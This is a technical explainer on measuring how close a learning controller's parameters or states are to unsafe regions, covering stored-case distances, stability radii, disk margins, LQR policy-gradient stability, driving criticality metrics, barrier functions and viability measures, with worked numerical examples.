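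Distance to the nearest safe trial measures how unfamiliar a set of parameters is. The learner can compute it without ever having had an accident, but it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true distance to the nearest unsafe parameters. Using it to judge danger requires a further assumption about how quickly safety can change as the parameters change.

### Risk as distance from stored cases

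*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) bases its method on this kind of distance. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial which action to take in each state to collect the most reward. The paper's measure applies to states, such as a helicopter's position and speed, but the same measure could also be used for controller settings.

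The learner keeps a memory of cases, each holding a state, the action taken there and an estimate of the reward to follow. A state has a risk of 0 if its straight-line distance to the nearest stored state is below a cut-off, and 1 otherwise. The method also needs a *baseline policy*, an existing controller that is safe but performs poorly.

1. The learner first copies the baseline. In a familiar state it repeats the action of the nearest case. In an unfamiliar one it takes the baseline's action and stores the result as a new case.
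2. It then tries to improve. In familiar states it adds small random changes to the stored actions, and in unfamiliar states it hands control to the baseline until it is back on known ground.
3. It updates the memory only after episodes that earned nearly as much reward as the best so far, within a tolerance of 5 per cent.

García and Fernández set the cut-off to the average distance between successive states in a run of the baseline. The values were 0.01 for parking a simulated car, 0.02 for balancing a pole on a cart, 0.3 for hovering a helicopter and 100 for managing a simulated company. The car moves half a metre per time step, so a cut-off of 0.01 suggests that they rescaled its coordinates, but they do not say how. The company's state has 12 variables, including material costs and financial expenses. Without rescaling, the variables with the largest values would almost entirely determine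 which states count as familiar.

### What the stored cases achieved

Copying the baseline caused no accidents in the car and pole tasks, and the resulting helicopter policy flew without crashing. A simpler copy of the helicopter baseline crashed continually. It had no cut-off and stored all 600,000 cases from 100 episodes, while the method's own memory had room for about 50,000. This comparison comes closest to testing the distance rule by itself, although the two copies also differed in how they collected their cases. For the simulated company, storing every case worked about as well as the method did.

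In the second stage, the number of accidents depended on the size of the random changes. With small changes, the car never crashed but parked little better than the baseline. With the size that earned the most reward, it averaged 78.8 collisions in 500 trials. The helicopter also avoided crashes with small and medium changes, but it hovered nearly as well as possible only with larger changes, which led to some crashes.

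García and Fernández compared their method with an evolutionary algorithm and with a learner that estimates the probability of failure from its past failures. Their method earned the most reward in three of the four tasks. On the helicopter task, the evolutionary algorithm earned slightly more but crashed far more often. All the tests were simulations, and the methods differed in too many ways to attribute the results to the distance rule.

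### Cliffs and harmless novelty

The rule assumes that no familiar state is an error state. García and Fernández acknowledge that accidents are unavoidable if the edge of the known region coincides with the edge of the error states. In their pole experiments, the runs with large random changes had 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials, when parts of the known region lay close to failure, and 117 in the next 8,000. The reward was highest with the pole upright and the cart centred, so learning moved the known region away from failure. In the parking task, better routes ran closer to the obstacle, so learning moved the region towards it.

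The running example shows both kinds of error. Suppose the learner has run safe trials at 3, 3.5, 4 and 7.8, and treats any setting within 0.5 of one of them as familiar. The familiar settings are then those in [2.5, 4.5] and [7.3, 8.3].

The rule correctly flags [1, 1.5). It also flags [1.5, 2.5) and (4.5, 7.3), which are merely untried and include setting B, where the margin is largest. It accepts every risky setting on the steep side, (7.5, 8], and even the unsafe settings between 8 and 8.3. The trial at 7.8 had a margin of only 0.6, but the rule accepts settings within 0.5 of it, just as it does for the trial at 4. With L = 3, the certified radius at 7.8 would be 0.2, which reaches exactly to the safety boundary at 8.

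Familiarity also stops indicating safety when the equipment changes. In the parking task, García and Fernández raised the random error in the steering from 0.1 to 0.3 without adding any exploration. Under the stored policy, the car had not collided in the earlier low-noise tests, but now it repeatedly hit the wall.

### Measuring parameters or behaviour

When the parameters are two controller gains, the distance between them and another pair has a physical meaning, because components drift and people mistype numbers. A neural network may have thousands of weights, and the distance between two lists of weights can be a very misleading measure of how differently the networks act.

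Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the bias. Multiplying z by 10 multiplies the output by 10, so dividing the next layer's weights by 10 cancels the change. For the cancellation to be exact, the biases of the layer that computes z must be multiplied by the same factor as its weights (*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, 2026).

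Suppose a policy has one such unit, with an incoming weight of 0.5, a bias of 0.2 and an outgoing weight of 2. For an input of 3, the unit outputs 1.7 and the action is 3.4. Rescaling by 10 changes the three parameters to 5, 2 and 0.2, so the unit outputs 17 and the action is still 3.4. The parameters have moved a straight-line distance of 5.2, but the policy is identical for every input.

Suppose a negative action at this input is unsafe. The output of a ReLU unit is never negative, so only a negative outgoing weight can make the action negative. The original parameters are therefore 2 away from the unsafe set, and the rescaled ones are 0.2 away. Rescaling by 1,000 would reduce the distance to 0.002. Rescaling can make the distance arbitrarily small without changing the network's behaviour.

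*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this symmetry to challenge some researchers' view that networks perform well on new data when small changes to their weights barely affect the training error. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling a network can make its error far more sensitive to such changes without altering what the network computes.

Parameter distance is the right measure when the parameters themselves might be disturbed. For example, if someone rounds the weights to save memory, an error of 0.3 can reverse the sign of the rescaled policy's action but not the original's, so the rescaled policy's short distance to unsafe parameters reflects a real risk. An engineer concerned with what a learning update will make a robot do needs a distance that ignores rescaling.

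*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) offers a compromise, bounding the difference between two networks' outputs using a distance between the products of weights along paths through each network. In the example, the path from the input has a product of 0.5 × 2 = 1 before rescaling and 5 × 0.2 = 1 after it, and the path from the bias has a product of 0.4 both times, so the path distance is correctly 0. However, networks that compute different functions can still have the same products. Incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and 1 give the same product as −1 and −1, but without biases the first unit responds only to positive inputs and the second only to negative ones.

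Rescaling is also only one way to change a policy's parameters without changing its actions. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) warns that a measure unaffected by rescaling may still change under other parameter changes that preserve the function. Comparing the actions directly avoids this problem.

### Distances between policies

If two policies each choose a single action in every state, we can measure the distance between their actions state by state. Many policies choose actions at random from a distribution, so we have to compare the distributions instead. The *Kantorovich distance* is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

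Suppose one policy always steers straight ahead, and another does so 90 per cent of the time and otherwise turns by 10 degrees. The distance between them is 0.1 × 10 = 1 degree. If the occasional turn were 90 degrees, the distance would be 9 degrees. A measure that compared only the probabilities would give the same distance in both cases.

Because the distance is an average, it can hide rare extremes. A policy that always turns by 1 degree is also 1 degree from the first policy. On a narrow bridge, that policy might be safe while an occasional 10-degree turn is not. The distance also depends on the choice of units again when an action combines quantities such as steering angle and braking force.

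### Staying close to a conservative policy

*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) derives a safety guarantee from the distance to a known conservative policy, such as driving a vehicle at a low constant speed. The learner must stay safe until the episode ends, even though the effect of its actions on the state is unknown and the only safety feedback after each action is whether that action was safe.

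They assume that a hidden score determines the probability that an action is safe in a given state, and that similar states and actions have similar scores. They also assume that the conservative policy can move the state by at most a distance v per step, and that deviating from its action by x adds at most e · x to that movement. If the conservative policy's own action changes by at most P per unit change in the state, then over the next n steps the score can drop by no more than

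a · {bn + (c − 1)x₀ + c(x₁ + … + xₙ₋₁) + xₙ},

where x₀ to xₙ are limits on the deviations from now to the end, b = (1 + P)v, c = 2 + (1 + P)e, and a limits how fast the score changes. The proof follows the state and the action from one step to the next and adds up the largest possible changes.

For example, let a = 0.1, v = 0.1, P = 1 and e = 0.5, so that b = 0.2 and c = 3. Suppose ten steps remain, the learner has shown that the current score is at least 6.5, and the score must stay above 6. Under a logistic model, a score of 6 means a 99.75 per cent chance of safety at each step. The conservative policy could lose at most 0.2, leaving 6.3. A policy that deviates by 0.2 at every step could lose 0.8, leaving 5.7, which is below the limit, so the learner may not commit to it. But the learner may deviate by as much as 1.5 now if it follows the conservative policy afterwards.

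Wachi and colleagues prove that if the learner keeps the guaranteed score above the required level, the probability that all the remaining actions are safe is at least a chosen value. The proof allows for a small chance that the learner has overestimated the current score. It covers policies that choose a single action per state. For random policies, they suggest using the Kantorovich distance to limit how much a policy's action distribution changes between states, and remark that the analysis then extends. That extension would need care, because their assumption limits how far the state can possibly move, while the Kantorovich distance is an average and doesn't limit the worst action.

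The LoBiSaRL algorithm was tested on 100 random 20-by-20 grid worlds, with 50 steps per episode. A move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time.

| Algorithm | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Reward only, no safety rule | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Linear safety model | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Safety of the next action only | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

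When the learner checked only its next action, it still took some unsafe actions. Looking ahead to the end of the episode eliminated these, but reduced the reward by about a tenth of what was available. The grid worlds followed the safety model that the proof assumes, so the test did not cover cases where the model or its constants are wrong.

The guarantee is also hard to maintain over long episodes. In the numerical example, the allowance for the conservative policy itself grows by 0.02 per step. A surplus of 0.5 in the score therefore covers 25 steps, even if the learner never deviates.

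## How far is a stable controller from instability?

A controller and its equipment form a loop: the controller reacts to the equipment's state, and its action then changes that state. Two controllers can have nearly equal gains and act almost identically at each moment, yet one loop settles while the other becomes unstable, because small differences build up as the loop repeats. For linear systems, engineers can calculate how large a change the loop tolerates before it becomes unstable.

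Let the state x be a list of numbers, such as a position error and a velocity. In this section A₀, A, B and K are matrices, as is usual in control theory. If the equipment follows dx/dt = A₀x + Bu and the controller applies the action u = −Kx, the closed loop follows

dx/dt = Ax, where A = A₀ − BK.

The loop is stable if every disturbance dies away, which happens exactly when all the eigenvalues of A have negative real parts. The obvious measure of safety is the *eigenvalue margin*, the distance from the rightmost eigenvalue to the imaginary axis. It equals the rate at which the slowest-decaying disturbance eventually dies away.

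### When the eigenvalues look safe

The closed-loop matrix with rows (−1, 100) and (0, −1) has both eigenvalues equal to −1, so its eigenvalue margin is 1. If the lower-left entry rises from 0 to 0.01, the eigenvalues become 0 and −2, and some disturbances no longer die away. If the entry rises any further, some disturbances grow.

The entry of 100 means that the second state strongly drives the first. While the lower-left entry is 0, the first state has no effect on the second. Changing that entry to 0.01 creates a feedback loop with a total strength of 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is enough to cancel the decay of both states.

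The eigenvalue margin would also be a poor safety function for a learner. If the lower-left entry is e, the margin is 1 − 10√e. Raising e from 0 to 0.0001 lowers the margin by 0.1, an average slope of 1,000. Between 0 and 0.000001 the average slope is 10,000, and it keeps growing over shorter steps, so the margin has no finite Lipschitz constant near e = 0.

### The stability radius

The *stability radius* is the size of the smallest change E for which A + E is no longer stable. The size of E is the greatest length it can give to a vector of length 1. Hinrichsen and Pritchard introduced the term in 1986. Noferini and Poloni (2026), in *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited*, a survey of such distances, cite earlier work by Van Loan (1985) on the nearest unstable matrix. *2D Eigenvalue Problem I* (2019) gives the formula

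r(A) = minimum over all real ω of σ_min(A − iωI),

where i is the square root of −1, ω is a frequency, and σ_min is the smallest singular value, the least length that a matrix can give to a vector of length 1. The formula follows in four steps.

1. Eigenvalues move continuously as the entries of a matrix change, so the smallest destabilising change puts an eigenvalue on the imaginary axis, at some point iω.
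2. A + E has the eigenvalue iω exactly when A + E − iωI is singular, meaning that it sends some non-zero vector to zero.
3. The smallest E that makes A − iωI singular has size σ_min(A − iωI).
4. The easiest frequency to destabilise gives the radius.

For the matrix above, σ_min is about 0.01 at ω = 0 and about 0.02 at ω = 1, and keeps rising. The stability radius is therefore about 0.01, a hundredth of the eigenvalue margin. If the entry of 100 were 0 instead, the eigenvalues would be the same but the radius would be 1.

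The radius cannot exceed the eigenvalue margin, because adding the margin to every diagonal entry moves the rightmost eigenvalue onto the imaginary axis. A small eigenvalue margin therefore proves that instability is near, but instability may also be near when the margin is large.

The radius, used as a safety function, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 because it is a distance to a set. A change of size s can therefore reduce it by at most s.

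The radius depends on units, as distances between parameters generally do. If the engineer measures the first state in units 100 times as large, the entry of 100 becomes 1 and the radius rises to 0.62, while the eigenvalues stay the same.

Demmel (1987), in *A counterexample for two conjectures about stability*, showed that Van Loan's algorithm for finding the minimum over all frequencies could overestimate the distance by an arbitrary amount, so a controller close to instability could look safe. Fan and Tsing (1989), in *A Method for Computing the Distance of a Stable Matrix*, instead computed the distance as a root of a polynomial. Their method also works for systems that move in discrete time steps, where the stability limit is a circle.

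### Which changes are possible?

The radius covers changes to every entry of the matrix, but on real equipment some entries may have to be zero for physical reasons. In the example, the distance to instability depends heavily on which entries can vary.

| Entries that can change | Smallest destabilising change |
|---|---|
| All | about 0.01 |
| Lower left only | 0.01 |
| Diagonal only | 1 |
| Upper right only | none |

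A *structured* stability radius allows only certain patterns of change. It is at least as large as the unstructured one, and more accurate if the engineer has chosen the right pattern. Structure can make the calculation much harder. Noferini and Poloni note that even deciding whether a given linear family of real matrices contains a singular one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The calculation is easier for some physical structures. *Computation of structured stability radii for Dissipative-Hamiltonian systems* (2025) treats models that separate energy storage from energy loss, and again obtains a radius by minimising a smallest singular value over frequencies.

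The formula for r(A) also allows the entries of E to be complex numbers. If the lower-left entry of the example is −1 instead of 0, the eigenvalues are −1 ± 10i, and a complex change of size about 0.2 can destabilise the loop. A real change must bring either the determinant to 0, which requires a change of size 1.01, or the sum of the diagonal entries to 0, which requires a change of size 1. The real stability radius is therefore 1, about five times the complex one.

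The larger figure is the right one if only fixed physical constants, such as a mass or a spring stiffness, are uncertain. The smaller figure is the better guide when the model may have left out dynamics, such as a filter or a delay that shifts the timing of a signal, because a complex change can represent them. *Approximating the Real Structured Stability Radius with Frobenius Norm Bounded Perturbations* (2017) credits a 1995 paper with the first constructive formula for the real radius.

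### From the system matrix to the gains

A learner usually changes the controller, not the equipment. If the gains change from K to K + Δ, the closed-loop matrix changes by −BΔ, whose size is at most the size of B times the size of Δ. Every gain change smaller than

r(A)/‖B‖

therefore keeps the loop stable. This is a certified radius, with r(A) as the margin and ‖B‖ as the Lipschitz constant.

The bound can be much smaller than the gain change needed to destabilise the loop. If a single actuator acts only on the first state, so that B = (1, 0), gain changes alter only the top row of the example matrix, and it takes a change of 1 to destabilise the loop. If the actuator acts only on the second state, gain changes alter only the bottom row, and a change of about 0.01 is enough. The bound is 0.01 in both cases. An engineer who knows B can calculate the exact distance for complex gain changes,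 which is 1 divided by the largest value of ‖(iωI − A)⁻¹B‖ over all frequencies ω. This gives 1 for the first actuator and about 0.01 for the second.

### Gain, phase and disk margins

Control engineers more often describe robustness with two older measures. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the loop's strength can change before the loop becomes unstable. The *phase margin* is the largest shift in timing the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle. Each margin holds only if the other quantity stays fixed.

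Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, explain why this can mislead, since real equipment differs from its model in both ways at once. They represent a combined change by a complex factor f, whose length is the change in gain and whose angle is the change in phase. The symmetric version allows

f = (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), for every complex δ smaller than α.

The *disk margin* is the largest α for which all these factors leave the loop stable. For example, α = 2/3 covers gains between half and double the intended value, along with many combinations of gain and phase.

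One loop analysed by Seiler and colleagues tolerates a gain factor of up to 3.6 alone or a phase shift of up to 29.1 degrees alone. Its disk margin is 0.46, and they calculate that raising the gain by only 23 per cent while shifting the phase by 23 degrees would destabilise it. Another loop has a phase margin of 45 degrees and tolerates gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1. These margins meet common design requirements, but a small combined change in gain and phase can destabilise the loop. Seiler and colleagues warn that automated design is prone to this problem, because an optimiser with many adjustable parameters may improve both the gain and phase margins while making the loop less robust to combined changes.

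One example is a simplified spinning satellite with two actuators. If only one actuator varies, the satellite stays stable at any positive gain, and the phase margin is 90 degrees. But if one actuator is 10 per cent weaker than expected and the other is 10 per cent stronger, the satellite becomes unstable.

The calculation is short. With actuator factors f₁ and f₂, the closed-loop matrix can have rows (−f₁, 10 − 10f₁) and (10f₂ − 10, −f₂). Its determinant, the product of the eigenvalues, is

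f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂).

If either factor is 1, the second term is zero and the loop is stable for any positive value of the other. With factors of 0.9 and 1.1, the determinant is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so one eigenvalue is positive.

When both factors are 1, this matrix has −1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Its eigenvalue margin and ordinary stability radius are both 1, so neither reveals the problem. The stability radius measures changes to the entries of the closed-loop matrix, and here a 10 per cent change in an actuator changes one entry by 1.

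The *multi-loop disk margin* allows each actuator to vary independently. For the satellite, the margin is 0.0997, which allows gain factors between 0.905 and 1.105. If the sensor signals can vary too, the margin falls to 0.0498, which allows gain changes of about 5 per cent. The margin is difficult to calculate exactly in general, but efficient algorithms give upper and lower bounds.

### Cost as a warning

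All these measures require a model of the equipment, which a learner may not have. It can, however, measure how much each trial costs. In the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) problem, a standard test case for learning controllers, the system moves in discrete steps and the cost of a gain matrix K is

C(K) = the average over starting states of the sum of xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ over all future steps.

Q and R are positive definite matrices that weight errors and control effort. The loop is stable if all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, point out that the cost becomes infinite when the loop turns unstable. The cost therefore cannot be smooth over the whole set of stabilising gains.

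A system with one state shows how quickly the cost rises. Let the next state be the current state plus the action, and let the action be −k times the state. Each step multiplies the state by 1 − k, so the loop is stable for k between 0 and 2. With both weights equal to 1 and an average squared starting state of 1,

C(k) = (1 + k²)/(2k − k²).

| Gain k | Distance to instability | Cost | Slope of the cost | Radius from the bound of Fazel and colleagues |
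|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 24.3 | 250 | 0.0054 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | 249 | 25,000 | 0.0005 |

Near the stability limit, each tenfold reduction in distance to the limit raises the cost about tenfold and the slope of the cost about a hundredfold. The cost therefore has no single Lipschitz constant over all stabilising gains, but for any chosen cap, it has one over the gains whose cost is below that cap.

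The last column comes from a result that Fazel and colleagues use to show that gains near a stabilising one are also stabilising. The neighbourhood contains every gain matrix within

σ_min(Q)μ / (4C(K)‖B‖(‖A‖ + 1))

of K, where μ is the smallest singular value of the average of x₀x₀ᵀ over the starting states x₀. The radius is inversely proportional to the cost. In the example, it is between an eighth and a twentieth of the true distance. A learner would need limits on the sizes of A and B to use it, but not a complete model.

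The warning is weaker if trials are short. At k = 1.99, the average cost of a 20-step trial is about 83. At k = 2.01, where the loop is unstable and the true cost is infinite, the average is about 123. We can't tell from these two numbers that the second controller will eventually fail. Fazel and colleagues' proof for learning without a model therefore requires trials long enough for the measured cost to approximate the infinite sum.

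### Staying inside the stabilising set

*Policy gradient* methods repeatedly change the gains in a direction that lowers the cost. Fazel and colleagues proved that these methods reach the best gains if the first controller is stable, the starting states cover every direction, and the steps are small enough.

The proof must also show that no step crosses the stability limit. If a step could cross it in one of the methods, lengthening that step gradually would reach a first point where the loop becomes unstable. Just before that point, the loop would still be stable and its cost would be no higher than at the start of the step. The cost bound would then guarantee a stable neighbourhood whose size cannot shrink to zero, so the unstable point would have to lie inside a stable neighbourhood, which is a contradiction.

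The argument is needed because the set of stabilising gain matrices is not always convex, so a learner that has found two good controllers cannot assume that the settings between them are safe. Fazel and colleagues give an example with three states. Two gain matrices each put all the loop's eigenvalues at 0, the centre of the unit circle, but the average of the two matrices gives eigenvalues of about 2.24 and −2.24, which lie outside the circle and make the loop unstable.

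*LQR through the Lens of First Order Methods* (2019) proved similar convergence results for several other gradient methods. It used linearly independent starting states, so that a finite cost implies a stable loop. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) extends the idea to the average cost over several systems. That average is infinite if the controller fails to stabilise even one of them, so capping it ensures that the controller stabilises them all.

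Noisy measurements make the guarantee harder to prove, because a badly estimated gradient can point towards the stability limit. Li and Xie (2026), in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, note that some earlier results assumed the controllers would stay stable throughout learning, which a safety guarantee has to prove. For each cost level, their proof gives a step radius within which every gain is stabilising. It shows that, with suitable step sizes, the cost stays below a cap with probability at least 1 − δ. The required number of interactions with the equipment grows only with a power of log(1/δ), so a much smaller risk of failure does not require vastly more data.

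If a learner starts without a stable controller, its cost is infinite, and *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (2025) explains that the gradient is then undefined. One solution is to discount future costs by a factor γ per step, which is equivalent to multiplying the closed-loop matrix by √γ. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) starts with a small γ, raises it gradually, and proves that this produces a stabilising controller with high probability. But the controllers tried along the way may be unstable on the real equipment, because discounting can bring an unstable eigenvalue below the stability limit of 1. With γ = 0.5, for example, an eigenvalue of 1.2 becomes 0.85. The method therefore suits simulators or short trials that can do no damage.

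Even a stable first controller and exact gradients are not enough if the starting states leave out a direction. Liu (2026), in *Boundary Collisions and Weak Excitation in LQR Policy-Gradient Flows*, separates the cost near a simple stability limit into a part that remains finite and a part proportional to

excitation of the critical mode / eigenvalue margin.

The critical mode is the pattern of motion that is about to become unstable, and its excitation measures how strongly the starting states set it off. If the excitation vanishes quickly enough as the margin shrinks, the cost stays finite up to the limit.

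Liu constructs a system with two states in which only the first varies at the start of a trial. For some stable starting gains, following the exact gradient continuously lowers the cost but reaches the stability limit in finite time. These gains form an open set, so a slight change in the starting controller does not remove the problem.

Adding even a little variation in the missing directions prevents the collision, but the controller may still come very close to the limit. If the added variation has strength ε, the smallest margin along Liu's trajectories is proportional to √ε for small ε. Making the variation 100 times weaker therefore cuts the smallest margin by a factor of about 10.

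## Why can a state far from an obstacle be the riskier one?

A stable controller eventually brings a car to rest, but the car may hit something first. That depends on both the controller's parameters and the car's *state*, here its position and speed.

Suppose a car is heading straight for an obstacle. As in the earlier example, the road is dry and the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 metres per second every second, so it needs at least v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. The *stopping margin* is the car's distance from the obstacle minus this stopping distance. The *time to collision* is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle at its current speed, which is the distance divided by the speed.

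| State | Distance | Speed | Stopping margin | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 2 s |
| Q | 30 m | 20 m/s | −10 m | 1.5 s |
| R | 10 m | 2 m/s | 9.6 m | 5 s |

Of the three states, only Q makes a crash certain. Even with the brakes fully on, the car hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. Yet judged by distance, Q is the safest state and R the riskiest.

The other two measures both rank Q first, but they rank P and R differently. By stopping margin, R is slightly riskier because it has 0.4 metres less to spare. By time to collision, P is riskier because the car is moving five times as fast. R has less room for error if the obstacle might be closer than the sensor reports, while P has less if the driver might brake late, because braking must begin within 1 second in P and within 4.8 seconds in R.

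### Where traffic measures disagree

Traffic researchers call such numbers criticality metrics. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) groups them into time-based, distance-based and reachability-based measures, and credits Hayward (1972) with time to collision. It also describes *time to brake*, the time left before braking must begin. This is 1 second for P, −0.5 seconds for Q and 4.8 seconds for R.

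Time to collision does not account for how well the car can brake. In this example, a crash is unavoidable once the time to collision in seconds is less than a tenth of the speed in metres per second. That threshold is 1 second at 10 metres per second and 3 seconds at 30. A car 75 metres away at 30 metres per second has 2.5 seconds left, which is too little to stop. P can stop in time even though it has only 2 seconds left. A fixed cut-off of 2.25 seconds would therefore flag P and miss the car that is going to crash.

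Measures also disagree when the obstacle moves. Suppose one car follows 5 metres behind another, both travelling at 20 metres per second. The time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing, but a distance measure would flag the situation immediately. If the front car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the rear driver does not react, they collide after 1.4 seconds. *Modified time to collision* includes the difference in acceleration, so it gives this figure, but only once the front car has started to brake.

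*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) examines about 30 measures for a car following another, including several versions of time to collision and averages over many situations, such as the collision rate. An average can help compare two automated driving systems, but it cannot show whether P or R is riskier now. According to the paper, some earlier comparisons covered only measures with the same physical meaning. Such a comparison would miss the disagreement about P and R, which is between a measure in metres and one in seconds.

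How dangerous a state looks also depends on what the driver is assumed to do. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, cites worst-time-to-collision, which assumes the least favourable movements. If the car might accelerate at 5 metres per second squared instead of braking, it could crash after 1.5 seconds from state P, 1.3 from Q and 1.6 from R. The three states then look almost equally dangerous, even though two of them are easy to survive.

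### States that are already lost

Q has not failed yet, but it is not *viable*. A state is viable if some sequence of actions from it avoids failure forever. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a spaceship hovering above the ground, where gravity gets stronger as the ship descends. There are five states, and the fifth is a crash. In the fourth, the ship is still in the air, but its thrusters are too weak to save it. The third is viable, but only one action avoids an eventual crash, and from there the ship can never climb back to the first two.

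A safety measure for states should therefore look ahead. The *Hamilton–Jacobi value* does this by starting from the *signed distance*, which is the distance to the obstacle for a state outside it and minus the depth for a state inside it. The value of a state is the lowest signed distance that will ever occur, assuming the best possible control:

V(x) = the maximum, over all ways of controlling the system from x, of the minimum signed distance from now on.

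For the car, the best control is full braking, and the lowest signed distance occurs when the car stops. V is therefore the stopping margin, which is 10 metres for P, −10 for Q and 9.6 for R. The value for Q is negative because the car's stopping distance is 10 metres longer than its distance to the obstacle.

When the system moves in discrete steps, a computer can find V by working backwards. It first sets V to the signed distance everywhere, then repeatedly replaces it with

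the smaller of the signed distance at x and the highest V that one action from x can reach.

Each round takes one more future step into account. The calculation requires a model of how actions change the state, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, the car, which has two, needs 10,000 points, while a system with six needs a trillion. Heim and colleagues describe how Fisac and others learned the model of a quadcopter during flight and used it to recompute the safe region. They stress that such guarantees are only as good as the model.

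V measures how many metres closer to the obstacle a state could be before a crash became unavoidable. It is not the distance to the nearest doomed state, because speed is also part of the state. P could be either 10 metres closer or 4.1 metres per second faster before a crash became unavoidable, while R could be 9.6 metres closer or 8 metres per second faster. Errors in the model also affect the two states differently. If the brakes are only half as strong as the engineer thinks, P's margin drops from 10 metres to 0, and R's from 9.6 to 9.2.

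### Barrier functions

The value of P shows that the car can still stop, but not how hard the driver must brake now. A *control barrier function* b sets a limit for each action. It is at least 0 for safe states and negative for all others, and in every safe state there must be an action for which

db/dt ≥ −α(b),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The function b may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to stop falling by the time it reaches 0. If the actions always satisfy this inequality, the system stays in the safe set.

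The stopping margin works as a barrier function for the car. If the car's acceleration is a, the margin changes at a rate of −v − va/5. With α(b) = 0.5b, the inequality requires the car to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more in P but allows it to accelerate at up to 7 in R, although the two margins are almost the same. How strict the inequality is depends on α. With α(b) = b, the car could keep a constant speed in P.

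Distance alone does not work as a barrier function, because it falls at a rate equal to the speed, and no action, including braking, can change the speed instantly. With α(b) = 0.5b, the distance in Q may fall by at most 15 metres per second, but it is falling by 20.

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use barrier functions to build a *safety filter*. The filter takes the action that some other controller proposes and replaces it, if necessary, with the closest action that satisfies the inequality. The learner doesn't know the system's dynamics, so it estimates them with a GP and uses a cautious value for db/dt:

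estimated rate − L · β · standard deviation,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of b. It also adds a small safety allowance to the inequality.

If the uncertainty is large, the filter may reject every action. Other methods then rely on a backup controller. Capone and colleagues instead try the action with the highest upper bound on db/dt, measure the result, update the GP and check the filter again. They prove that, with high probability, some action will pass the filter before the system leaves the safe set, if the learner can take measurements quickly enough. The proof also requires a limit on how fast the state can change and a bound on the RKHS norm. In simulations, the method kept a cruise control system and a quadcopter safe without any data collected beforehand.

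### Adding approach speed to distance

Engineers can also correct a plain distance by adding a term for speed. Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, use a *safety index*,

φ = σ + D_minⁿ − Dⁿ − k · dD/dt,

where D is the distance to the obstacle, D_min is the smallest permitted distance, and σ, n and k are numbers that the designer chooses. A positive φ signals danger. A fast approach makes dD/dt strongly negative, so it raises φ even when D is large.

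If σ and D_min are 0 for the car, the index φ becomes kv − Dⁿ, because dD/dt = −v. With n = 1, φ is positive exactly when the time to collision is less than k. If k is 1 second, φ is −10 for P, −10 for Q and −8 for R. The index is therefore negative for Q even though Q is dangerous, and it makes R look riskiest.

A larger k solves this problem but flags more harmless states. To keep φ from rising above 0 at 20 metres per second, the car must be able to brake at 20/k, so k must be at least 4 seconds. P is then flagged too, although it has 10 metres to spare. An exponent of n = 0.5 suits the car better because, with k = 0.316, the index is positive exactly when the car can no longer stop. The index is −1.3 for P, 0.8 for Q and −2.5 for R, so it ranks P as riskier than R, while the stopping margin ranks R as riskier than P.

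Zhao and colleagues do not need the exact dynamics because they fit a GP to example movements collected before learning starts. They set n to 1 and choose k large enough to guarantee, with high probability, a safe action in every state. For each action, they calculate an upper bound on the next value of φ by adding L · β · standard deviation to the value of φ at the predicted next state, where L is the Lipschitz constant of φ. The chosen action must reduce φ if φ is positive, and otherwise must keep φ from becoming positive.

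The researchers tested the rule on a simulated two-joint robot arm moving at random near a wall. The method arrived at k = 2.54 after collecting 2,516 example movements. With this value, they found a safe action in every state they sampled, whereas with k = 0.1 many states had none. The upper bound on φ also held throughout 2,000 time steps.

In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the safeguard reduced violations to about 1 per cent of those made by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with similar rewards. Two algorithms designed for safe learning did not reach zero violations even with their limit on violations set to zero. The tests used an approximation of the GP that could handle more data, and the formal guarantee does not cover this approximation.

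### Counting the actions that still work

Heim and colleagues measure a state's safety by the number of actions that lead from it to a viable state or, if actions are continuous, by the size of the set of such actions. A state where this measure is small requires precise control, and a doomed state has a measure of 0.

Suppose the driver picks an acceleration between −5 and 5 metres per second squared and holds it for one second. In R, any choice leaves the car able to stop afterwards. In P, only choices from −5 to 0 do, half the range. In Q, none do. The measure therefore ranks Q as the riskiest state, followed by P and then R.

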